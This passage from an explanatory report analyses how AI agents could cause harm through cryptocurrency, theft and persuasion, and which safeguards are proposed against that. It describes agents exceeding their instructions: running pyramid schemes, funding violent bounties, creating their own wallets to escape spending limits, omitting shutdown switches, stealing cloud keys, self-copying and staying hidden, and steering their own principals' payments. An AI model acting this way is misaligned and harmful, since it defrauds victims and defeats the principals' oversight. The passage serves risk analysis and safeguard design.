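Marino and Juels believe that cryptocurrency and smart contracts create new kinds of AI harm that ordinary money does not. In their running example, an operator tells an agent to increase its cryptocurrency holdings however it sees fit. The agent launches a smart contract that runs a pyramid scheme, paying early investors with later investors' money.

The first kind of harm, "autonomy", arises because no bank or government controls a blockchain and what people put on it is permanent. A pyramid scheme that an agent puts on a blockchain may be impossible to delete, so it could keep taking victims' money after the operator shuts the agent down. Autonomy also covers conduct that looks harmless at first, such as trading cryptocurrency normally to pay for computing power that the agent later uses in an attack.

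"Anonymity" comes from using addresses instead of names. Investigators might not be able to trace the scheme to the agent that wrote it, or even tell that an AI was responsible. Marino and Juels add that if nobody can distinguish agents' transactions from people's, researchers can't measure how much harm agents do, and regulators can't judge how strict to be. The attempts to count agents in x402 payments ran into this problem.

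The third heading, "automaticity", concerns payments that a smart contract makes automatically once someone meets its conditions. A criminal who would never trust an unknown buyer might accept a job if a smart contract already held the reward. In the example, the agent uses its profits to fund a bounty for a violent crime, and the offer stays open even after the agent is gone. Honest suppliers might also unknowingly sell computing power to an agent.

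Automaticity is probably the weakest of the three in practice. A smart contract has to check whether someone has met its conditions, which is easy for a transfer of tokens but hard for most events in the physical world. For those events, it needs an outside source of information, which people can dispute, corrupt or shut down.

Marino and Juels propose four groups of safeguards:

- Developers should test agents for harmful uses of cryptocurrency before release, including agents that nobody intends to give a wallet.
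- Wallets and contracts for agents should have spending limits, human co-signers, reversible transactions or a way to shut them down.
- Exchanges and wallet companies should watch for signs of agent activity, using existing fraud-detection systems where possible.
- Platforms that can freeze funds could require a person to approve unusual transactions, for example with a fingerprint or face scan.

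Testing agents that have no wallet is sensible because an agent could learn to create one. That possibility also limits the second group of safeguards, since a principal can put a spending limit on the wallet it provides but not on one the agent makes for itself. Similarly, an agent that wanted its pyramid scheme to last would leave out the shutdown switch. Controls at exchanges and computing providers are more useful against such an agent, because it has to deal with those companies whichever wallet it uses. Those controls are weaker if agents can pass identity checks, which is why RepliBench tests whether they can.

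Marino and Juels acknowledge that reasonable people disagree with them. Some scholars think blockchains are easier to control than the argument assumes, for example because issuers can freeze stablecoins. Marino and Juels agree that such controls make the harms milder, and they base several of their safeguards on them. Others think the underlying problems of AI error, misuse and misalignment are exaggerated or solvable.

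A third view is that these are familiar blockchain crimes with an AI committing them. Marino and Juels reply that agents can operate at a much larger scale, make errors of their own and pursue intermediate goals that nobody gave them. This supports the claim that agents could make the harms worse, but it doesn't show that the harms are a new kind, since human criminals already run permanent scams from anonymous addresses. The policy question doesn't depend on whether the harms are classed as new. Allen and colleagues say that which of these threats are realistic is an open research question.

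### Theft and persuasion

An agent that wanted resources could steal them, which can be far quicker than earning them. At the Remote Labor Index's average price, an agent would need about 1,700 accepted freelance projects to earn $1 million. The thieves who robbed the trading platform Drift moved more than $280 million in about six hours. An agent could also steal computing power directly by using someone else's cloud keys. If it can break into computers and copy itself onto them, it doesn't need to pay for computing power to keep running.

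Theft can expose an agent. The owner of a hijacked server may notice and shut it down, and a large theft of cryptocurrency attracts investigators. Someone who sells a server to a paying customer has no reason to investigate. An agent that wanted to stay hidden might therefore prefer a modest, honest income, even if it could steal much more.

Persuading someone with money to help avoids some of the drawbacks of both. That person can open a bank account, pass an identity check, sign a lease and take the blame, none of which an agent can legally do for itself. Truth Terminal's grant from Andreessen may be an example, but in Project Vend the customers persuaded the agent more often than it persuaded them. A helper can also change their mind or tell someone what the agent asked for.

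The easiest person for a misaligned agent to persuade may be its own principal, who already relies on its advice. An agent that recommends suppliers, drafts budgets or prepares payments can direct money without having a wallet. If a company limits its agent's wallet to $200 but has a busy manager approve whatever payments the agent prepares from a $1 million account, it could lose far more through those approvals than through the wallet.
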